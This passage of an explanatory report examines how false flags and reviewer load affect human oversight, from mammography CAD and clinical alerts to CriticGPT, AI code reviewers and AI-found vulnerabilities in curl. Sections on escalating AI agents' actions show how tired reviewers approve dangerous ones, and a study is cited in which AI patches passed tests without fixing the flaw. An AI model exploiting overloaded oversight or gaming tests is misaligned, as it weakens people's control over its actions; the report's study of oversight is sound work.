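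This difficulty was easy to overlook in test sets, which contained a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening does. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a radiologist had cleared them. With CAD, the radiologists identified these cancers in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, and called back the other women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. CAD marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases and marked something in 73 of the 89 healthy women, or fewer than five healthy women for each correctly marked cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, roughly the rate in screening, CAD would mark more than 300 healthy women for each correctly marked cancer.

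Freer and Ulissey's design may also have made CAD look better than it was. Each radiologist recorded a verdict without CAD, then immediately looked at the marks and recorded a second verdict. Any cancer added at the second step counted as a gain. But a radiologist who knows that CAD is about to check the image may search it less carefully the first time. That lapse would not show up in the results, because the first reading is also the baseline.

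There is some evidence of such over-reliance. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. But they also cite a large reader study in which CAD did not change radiologists' verdicts in either direction. Unfamiliarity with the software is less likely to explain the disappointing results, because excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change them.

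### How long radiologists spend on false marks

Radiologists who reject almost every CAD mark might stop looking at the marks properly, in which case false marks would take up little time. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues expected to find this in *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (2020). Tchou and colleagues had earlier watched radiologists at work and timed them before and after they looked at the marks. CAD added 19% to their reading time, and looking at more marks took longer. Schwartz and colleagues doubted that this was true of everyday work, because they had the impression that radiologists disregard marks when there are many, and because people may be more conscientious when watched.

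The study used the records of 1,832 mammograms read by 10 radiologists at one hospital, and measured reading time as the time between signing one report and signing the next. To limit interruptions, it included only weekend sessions, when radiologists usually read alone and can leave when they finish. It also excluded unusually long times. The mammograms had between 0 and 17 marks each, with a median of 2.

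Their model predicts the logarithm of the reading time:

ln(time) = constant + 0.0426 × number of marks + adjustments

The regression adjusts for the number of images, the radiologist's verdict and breast density, and it lets both the constant and the effect of a mark differ between radiologists. Since e^0.0426 is about 1.0435, each additional mark lengthens the reading by 4.35% (95% interval 2.8% to 5.9%). A mammogram that would take 120 seconds with no marks takes 125 seconds with one, 148 with five and 184 with ten.

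The data therefore contradicted the researchers' hypothesis and agreed with the results of Tchou and colleagues. The effect did not appear to level off as the number of marks increased, but at least three quarters of the mammograms had four marks or fewer, so there is little evidence about larger numbers. An earlier analysis of the same data had found no significant effect because it tested each radiologist separately, and none of them had read enough mammograms for the effect to show up. Anyone who evaluates a tool by analysing a few reviewers separately could miss an effect for the same reason.

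Some of the extra time may not be due to the marks. CAD probably puts more marks on complicated images, which would take longer to read anyway, and the adjustments may not fully allow for this. But direct timings give a similar answer. Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, cite a study in which radiologists spent 7.3 seconds on each marked mass and 3.2 seconds on each marked calcification, which added about 6% and 3% to the reading time. The estimate by Schwartz and colleagues also leaves out the few seconds spent looking at a CAD image with no marks, because every mammogram in their study had been through CAD.

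Radiologists thus seem to spend around five seconds on each mark, even though they reject nearly all of them. This matters most for a department with a backlog. On the optimistic view, CAD increases the cancers found per mammogram by 20%, but by Tchou's timings it also increases the time per mammogram by 19%. The number of cancers found per hour hardly changes, so the department would find about as many by switching CAD off and reading more mammograms. If radiologists have time to read every mammogram even with CAD on, the extra cancers found would be a gain.

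Newer software can raise far fewer false flags. Mayo and colleagues ran an AI-based CAD program and an older one on the same 245 mammograms. The newer program made 69% fewer false marks per image and left 48% of the cancer-free mammograms unmarked, compared with 17% for the older one. The researchers calculated from other people's timings that this would save about 13 seconds per mammogram, but they did not time any radiologists. Both programs marked all three cancers in the set, but three is too few to show that the newer program misses no more than the older one. A program with a recall of only 37% would mark all three about one time in 20.

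### Reading with newer AI tools

Some AI tools make reading faster. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans had at least one false flag. With AI, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds and recall rose from 88% to 97%. The radiologists correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients with or without AI.

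These averages hide a large difference between beginners and experts. With AI, the three least experienced readers, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less, improved their recall from 69% to 100%. But the share of healthy patients they cleared fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The effect of false flags is clearer at the falsely flagged spots themselves, where these readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 with and without AI.

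False flags also made work for other people. The beginners recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of those 30 false flags, compared with 9 when they read the same spots without AI. Over their 60 readings, AI saved them about 64 minutes but led to 12 more MRI recommendations, or one for about every five minutes saved. Each follow-up needs a scanner, staff and another reading, so it probably takes far more than five minutes of the hospital's time. Timing only the first reading would make the AI look like a clear improvement. Two radiologists said that for legal reasons they would feel compelled to follow up a flag even if they doubted it, so better judgment alone might not prevent the extra follow-ups.

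The order of work probably explains much of the difference in speed between this tool and CAD. A radiologist using CAD searches the whole scan and then checks the marks, so the marks can only add time. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's flags first, which may have let the readers shorten their own search. A shorter search is risky if the AI misses something. The researchers chose the scans for the AI's correct and false flags, not for its misses, so the higher recall doesn't show how readers would do when the AI overlooks an aneurysm. Many of the readers were not very worried about misses and assumed that the software's developers had made it sensitive.

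Evidence on lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer, fits this explanation but is too imprecise to confirm it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies from 2010 to 2022 that used CAD or newer AI on CT scans. Showing radiologists the flags after their own reading added an average of 78 seconds per case, while showing them during the reading saved 11 seconds. Both results could be due to chance. The second comes from two studies, and its 95% interval runs from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower.

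The same review found that assistance raised radiologists' recall by about 14 percentage points in the three studies with enough data to combine. False positives increased by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan in four of the five studies that counted them. Some of the additional nodules may not have been worth finding, because current screening guidelines focus on nodules larger than 6 mm and smaller ones are very rarely malignant.

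### Alerts that clinicians stop accepting

Doctors also get alerts from their prescribing and patient-record software, and they override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A common explanation is alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that people use this term for two processes. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it.

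They tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software had shown these clinicians almost 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a vaccine was due, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year.

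The results favour overload. A clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one per visit. Acceptance fell by 10% for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitisation. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload either.

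A 30% drop per reminder is steep enough that sending more reminders could reduce the total number accepted. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, the pattern would continue as follows:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6.9% | 0.41 |

The total is highest at just under three reminders per visit, and the typical clinician in the study received 3.2. This estimate is rough. At the upper end of the confidence interval, acceptance falls by 18% per reminder and the total peaks at about five. The estimate also compares different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, so a clinic that added one reminder might see a smaller drop in acceptance.

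Lower acceptance of alerts isn't necessarily harmful, because a doctor who rejects the same reminder for the third time may be right. Ancker and colleagues could not judge whether each of more than a million alerts was appropriate, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones. To find out whether false flags make reviewers worse, an evaluator needs to measure how often reviewers accept correct flags, for instance by seeding defects and varying the number of false flags around them.

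Hospital monitoring provides more direct signs of harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from these devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. When false alarms were frequent, staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases deliberately turned alarms off. This resembles what Axelsson predicted for his security officer.

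Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can be misleading, because people who ignore a tool may rarely complain about it. A hospital worker quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

### Less time for each case

Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. Time pressure could still have an effect, because yearly totals don't measure how rushed each appointment is. A part-time doctor who has to rush every appointment would count as having a light workload.

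Patent examination is a better test because the office sets how many hours examiners get per application. When promotions cut those hours, the examiners mentioned earlier searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Promotion normally comes with experience, which should make an examiner better at the job, so the lost hours are a more likely cause than a lack of skill. Naito concludes from this evidence that cutting review time makes review more lenient as well as less reliable.

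The leniency makes sense because an examiner has to find earlier work that describes an invention to reject it as not new, but can grant the patent after finding nothing. Running out of time therefore favours approval. The same is probably true of someone who has to approve an AI agent's actions and needs a specific reason to stop one. In other jobs, the cautious choice may be easier, as it seems to have been for the beginners who recommended follow-up MRIs. Evaluators should measure wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, since time pressure could increase one while reducing the other.

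### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on which errors reach them. Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the ones that remain show people who look more alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people spot these remaining errors. They gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photos each. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's verdict.

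The volunteers accepted about 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of settings, where the algorithm matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. They accepted 21% of those from the strictest range, where it matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. They rejected about a third of the genuine matches.

A stricter setting is still much safer overall. Suppose the software compares 10 million pairs of different people. At a setting of 1 in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates let through about 900. At 1 in 100,000, it produces 100, and reviewers let through about 21. But someone who measured the reviewers at the first setting and assumed their accuracy would stay the same would expect only 9 to get through at the second. The reliability scores in *READY or Not* depend on a similar assumption about reviewers.

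The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but volunteers accepted false matches from one almost twice as often as from another. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore test how often people catch a tool's mistakes, as well as how many mistakes it makes. The figures may not apply directly to real checkpoints, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range and used high-quality photos. Each volunteer also reviewed only 12 pairs, too few to show what happens when reviewers get tired.

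Rarer errors may give reviewers less reason to check carefully. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that an organisation has to pay more to keep people vigilant as its AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $2 and always finds an error if there is one, and the reviewer earns a bonus only for finding one. If one output in ten contains an error, the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 does, it must be at least $2,000. If the bonus also covered seeded defects, a smaller one would make checking worthwhile, because reviewers would have more errors to find.

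### Why escalating everything can catch less

If reviewers become less reliable as their load grows, sending them more items can reduce the number of problems they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for an AI agent that proposes actions such as running commands or deleting files. A tool scores each action for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and escalates the others to a person. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions the reviewer has already seen:

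r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before getting tired. With C at 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking:

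| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The tool approves dangerous actions itself if it escalates too few, and a tired reviewer approves dangerous ones if it escalates too many. The best share of actions to escalate lies in between, and it is larger for the reviewer who can do 50 reviews before tiring.

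In this model, a false flag does damage by delaying the real problems behind it until the reviewer is more tired. In another hypothetical batch of 125 actions, 33 are dangerous and C is 25. The tool escalates 60 actions, including 30 of the dangerous ones, in random order. The reviewer's reliability averages 79% over the 60 reviews, so they stop about 24 dangerous actions. If the tool escalates all 125, average reliability falls to 48% and the reviewer stops about 16. The additional 65 reviews include three more dangerous actions, of which the reviewer stops one or two, but the added fatigue makes the reviewer miss about nine others they would have stopped.

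Putting the most suspicious items first would prevent this loss. If the reviewer saw the original 60 actions before the other 65, the later reviews could not affect the earlier ones, and the total would rise slightly. This ordering is possible for a batch of finished work, such as a day's code changes, but much harder for an agent's actions, because the agent may need approval for one action before it can propose the next.

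The reviewers in Turan's study are simulated. He assumed that they tire and chose the numbers in the formula, and he says the best escalation rate is below 100% as a direct consequence of that assumption. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and they may recover after a break. None of the human studies above measured accuracy against the number of reviews in a session, so they can't show whether reliability falls as steeply as he assumed or when the decline begins.

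Escalating more can also reduce the number of real problems confirmed when reviewers never tire but hurry to get through everything. Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes, and the chance that a check confirms a real problem follows Koopman's law, with an average search time of 5 minutes. A tool that raises 20 flags, 10 of them correct, leaves 6 minutes for each. The reviewer confirms 70% of the real problems, or 7. A more sensitive tool raises 60 flags, 12 of them correct. With 2 minutes for each, the reviewer confirms 33% of the real problems, or 4.

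Ranking the 60 flags doesn't help if the reviewer still spends 2 minutes on each. The reviewer has to leave the least promising ones unopened, which many people may find hard to do once a tool has flagged them. A team can instead limit how many flags the tool shows per shift. To find the best limit, the team can randomly assign different limits to different shifts and compare recall at budget, counting any real problem among the hidden flags as a miss.

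## Flags in code review

Developers often ignore a tool that comments on their code if many of its comments are useless. Google had this problem with static analysis, software that looks for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the company's solution. Google counts a finding as false if the developers who see it take no action, and it allows a check to comment during code review only if at most 10% of its findings are false.

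Under this rule, a correct warning about something too trivial to fix counts as a false flag, but a mistaken warning that leads somebody to improve the code doesn't. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether each finding is right. But it doesn't count the bugs that a check misses, so a developer can meet the limit by removing every check that isn't certain.

The limit is much stricter than the 8% threshold in the earlier example, where the bug would take two hours to fix later. For that bug, a 90% threshold would make sense only if each false flag did about 17 hours of damage instead of 4 minutes. A limit this strict fits small faults better, since the same formula gives a threshold of 91% for a fault that would take only 7 minutes to fix later. It can also make sense for serious bugs if false flags cause developers to stop reading the tool's comments, because each false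 flag then makes them more likely to miss later correct ones.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, as a tool for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer containing code, quotes each passage it flags as faulty and explains why. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes its training and testing.

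The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into Python answers that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They could also run an AI critic on the altered code, and were told to use only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had spotted. Compared with these, the inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, but less like the errors a model makes.

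Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it covered every clear and severe problem, whether it mentioned the known bug, and whether it contained nitpicks or "hallucinated" (invented) problems. They also gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers trained a second model, a reward model, to predict the overall ratings and used its predictions to train CriticGPT.

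CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard.

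A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. The researchers adjusted this balance with a search procedure that forces the model to highlight passages. For each answer, it generates 28 samples and chooses the critique with the highest score:

score = reward model's rating + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more spurious claims. The operator can change the bonus without retraining the model. The standard setting produced about four highlighted passages per answer.

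McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. Finding out would have meant collecting separate ratings at each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive. It would be simpler to ask how many bugs contractors would catch in a working day. At 50 minutes per critique, a contractor reviews about 9.6 answers in eight hours. If longer AI critiques added 5 minutes per answer for dismissing false claims, the contractor would review about 8.7 answers and would have to catch 10% more bugs per answer to catch the same number in a day.

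The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. These contractors often deleted its comments but less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They included fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those of unaided people. The contractors therefore mostly improved the tool's precision and rarely made up for what it missed.

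In another experiment, the researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. If both kinds of check take equally long, rechecking flagged answers finds about four times as many problems per hour as rechecking answers at random. The true advantage may be smaller, because reading a critique can also lead someone to judge a good answer as bad.

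### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a program. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable reviewer on every code change within the company. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall for this reviewer so that developers would not bypass it.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. A change can look correct there and still break another part of the program that depends on the old behaviour. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. OpenAI improved both precision and recall by giving it access to the whole repository (all the project's files) and letting it run code. It then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A model that can open other files and run a test can check some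 suspected problems before a person has to.

Giving the AI reviewer more computing time has a similar effect. On a set of known issues, it found a large share of the serious ones with a small computing budget, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Computing costs money but doesn't use up human reviewers' attention, so a team short of reviewers may benefit from a slower, more expensive tool.

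OpenAI uses a different kind of checker to grade code automatically while it trains models. False alarms from these checkers take up no reviewer time, so the company tunes them to catch as many mistakes as possible. They can also have extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to guess from an incomplete description what a developer intended, and it loses people's trust if it guesses wrong too often. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for both jobs. False alarms in training still do some harm, since a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may write overcautious or stilted code.

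The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. By Google's rule, about half of the reviewer's flags are therefore false, far above the 10% limit. They could still be well worth reading, because 46% is far above the 8% threshold for a two-hour bug.

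The figure may be lower for Codex's changes because the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or because people who delegate a task are less willing to go back and edit the result. In the test with limited computing time, recall on known issues fell faster for Codex's code than for human code, which is some evidence for the first explanation. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so if it doesn't detect a certain kind of bug, it could write the bug and then fail to comment on it.

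### Why the share of comments acted on is not recall

A bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it can't affect the share of comments that people act on. Suppose Codex writes 1,000 changes and the reviewer leaves one comment on each of 360. If 46% of the comments lead to edits, and each of these edits fixes a real bug, the reviewer has helped catch about 166 bugs. Its recall depends on how many bugs are in the other 640 changes:

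| Share of the other 640 changes with a bug | Bugs missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 93% |
| 10% | 64 | 72% |
| 30% | 192 | 46% |

OpenAI's field figures fit all three rows equally well. The table also assumes at most one bug per change, so recall would be lower if the reviewer found one bug in a change and missed another. To tell the rows apart, someone would have to audit a random sample of the changes that got no comment.

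The share of comments acted on also only approximates precision. Authors may accept a wrong suggestion because it is easy to apply, or ignore a correct one because they have a deadline. More than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but reactions are an imperfect measure too, because people who ignore a comment may not react to it.

OpenAI measured recall only on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any bug that reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This is better evidence about missed bugs, but they give no figure, and other changes at the company could have caused the drop.

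### A company that doubled its output

Independent field studies have looked more closely at reviewer time and later defects. In the Meta trial described earlier, AI-written fixes slowed reviewers down until the company hid them by default. A longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows how review changed when AI greatly increased the amount of code. It analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026.

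In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year by using AI. The company reached it in the tenth month. By then, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Each reviewer's load had roughly doubled, and AI had taken over much of the review:

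| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The fall in human coverage looks larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, only about 10% more per reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers had a nearly fixed amount of time for detailed review, and that most of the extra changes went to the AI or got a quick approval. Some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading, which the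 records can't show.

After the goal was set, AI-written changes that did go to a person took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues suggest that reviewers were engaging more with these changes.

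The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that AI review catches as much as human review did, because people undo a change only after they notice a problem, and many security holes and design faults go unnoticed for a long time. The total number of faults may also have risen, since each developer was producing more code. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of changes undoing earlier work rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8.

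AI-written code and AI review spread through the company at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so other companies might see a smaller increase in code and therefore less pressure on reviewers. Still, the study shows that a company can meet a target for merged code while losing much of its human review, and that the loss would not show up in either the target or the usual quality figures.

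### A backlog of AI-found vulnerabilities

Searching existing software for security holes can produce an even larger excess of flags. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its most capable models for finding vulnerabilities. The company also reports some of its models' findings to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The people who maintain these projects then have to check and fix them. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

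| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates. If they did all of that work in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need almost three more years at that pace to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new. The company also has not reported some confirmed bugs because of limited capacity.

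Maintainers are a second bottleneck. They had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic counted 629 patches, but *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck found 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 marked as reported but not fixed. Anthropic's total is probably the better estimate because it includes fixes released by maintainers who never replied to the report.

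Even the higher figure doesn't show that maintainers will leave the other 88% unfixed. Patches take time, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had reported only 1,596 vulnerabilities by May 22, according to an announcement that Coopersmith passed on to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The total more than tripled in the next five months.

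The outside firms' results give a precision of 94.2%, but this number doesn't measure the share of findings worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix. Google would count the bugs nobody fixes as false. The firms also did not review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe. The precision of the remaining 31,590 candidates could be quite different.

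The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show how much the definition matters. They had asked Anthropic to scan their code, and on November 5 they received 45 reports of security vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, who leads the project, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
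| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision is 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The lower figure is partly due to curl having recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Still, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks far too many of them present an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. Many of the reports described problems no user had ever run into.

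Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that curl had been getting three or four security reports a week. Assessing each one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. At that rate, 45 reports would arrive over 11 to 15 weeks. If each took four person-hours, the team would spend 180 hours on them, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability, before fixing anything. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

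Higher precision alone would not solve this problem. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up AI reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The reports are now usually accurate, but there are too many of them, and each still takes time to read, partly because AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines.

### When a missed flaw is very costly

The case for high recall is strongest in security. Anthropic describes a flaw that one of its models found in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and make a fake bank website look legitimate. If checking a report takes four hours and one report in 1,000 reveals a flaw like that, finding each one takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. That would probably still be worth it. A tool that reported only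 fairly certain flaws could leave this one in place.

Leaving out a flag is also riskier when attackers can use similar tools. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems. He was thinking of people who would report them, but a criminal could find them too. If the defenders' tool leaves out a flaw to save time, anyone with a more sensitive tool could still find and exploit it.

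But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so a tool's recall is the wrong measure once it finds more than maintainers can handle. A long list of minor reports can delay the fix for a serious one. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This suggests that a typical finding is much less urgent than the wolfSSL flaw. However, the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the holes before attackers could use them, and VulnCheck itself sells information about vulnerabilities.

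Both sides can be right if the tool searches widely and people work through its findings in order of expected harm, which requires a reasonable estimate of severity. In curl's batch, the AI rated 44 reports as low and one as medium, and the maintainers judged none worse than low. They could have reviewed any report of a serious flaw before this batch and lost little. One batch can't show how often the AI would rate a severe flaw as minor, the mistake that would make this approach dangerous.

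Since October 26, 2026, curl has kept reports of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities private and asked people to post the rest publicly so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that the policy doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. He accepts this because the main maintainers are overloaded. He doubts that many serious flaws will be made public by mistake, since reporters almost never understate a problem. The project can't simply drop low-severity reports, because if it refuses to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and have another organisation register it.

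AI could also help with the fixes, but somebody has to check those too. Some of the patches submitted with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, so a maintainer who relied on the tests would have accepted them. The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities, so the results may be too pessimistic for simple ones.

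The organisation that runs the tool can also do more of the checking. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports only positive experiences, which he credits to accurate findings and the skilled people behind them, who also contributed dozens of changes to curl's code. Aisle's reports arrived over a longer period, and some predate curl's stricter standard, so they can't be fairly compared directly with the 45 reports. But Aisle's engineers did work that a bulk email of unchecked findings would have left to the maintainers.

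## Letting AI decide which items a person judges

A tool that only raises flags leaves every verdict to a person. With deferral, the AI decides most items itself, so reviewers spend their time on a small part of the work. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The AI answers every item.
2. The system estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. One common method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of its answers that agree.
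3. The system keeps the answers whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. People judge the remaining items, and their verdicts replace the AI's.

Compared with using the AI alone, deferral changes accuracy by

s × (h − a)

where s is the share of items that go to people, h is the share of those items that people get right, and a is the share of the same items that the AI would have got right. Deferral therefore helps only if people beat the AI on the items they receive.

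If the AI is more accurate than people overall, passing its least confident items to people improves accuracy only if its confidence tracks correctness. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of items, people are right on 80%, and the AI passes people the 20% it is least confident about. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those items are a random sample, and accuracy falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If the AI is right on only 60% of those items and people are right on 75%, accuracy rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points.

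An AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help choose which answers a person should check. For example, an AI that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, the scores can't be used to pick out the ones more likely to be wrong.

### Reviewers with limited capacity

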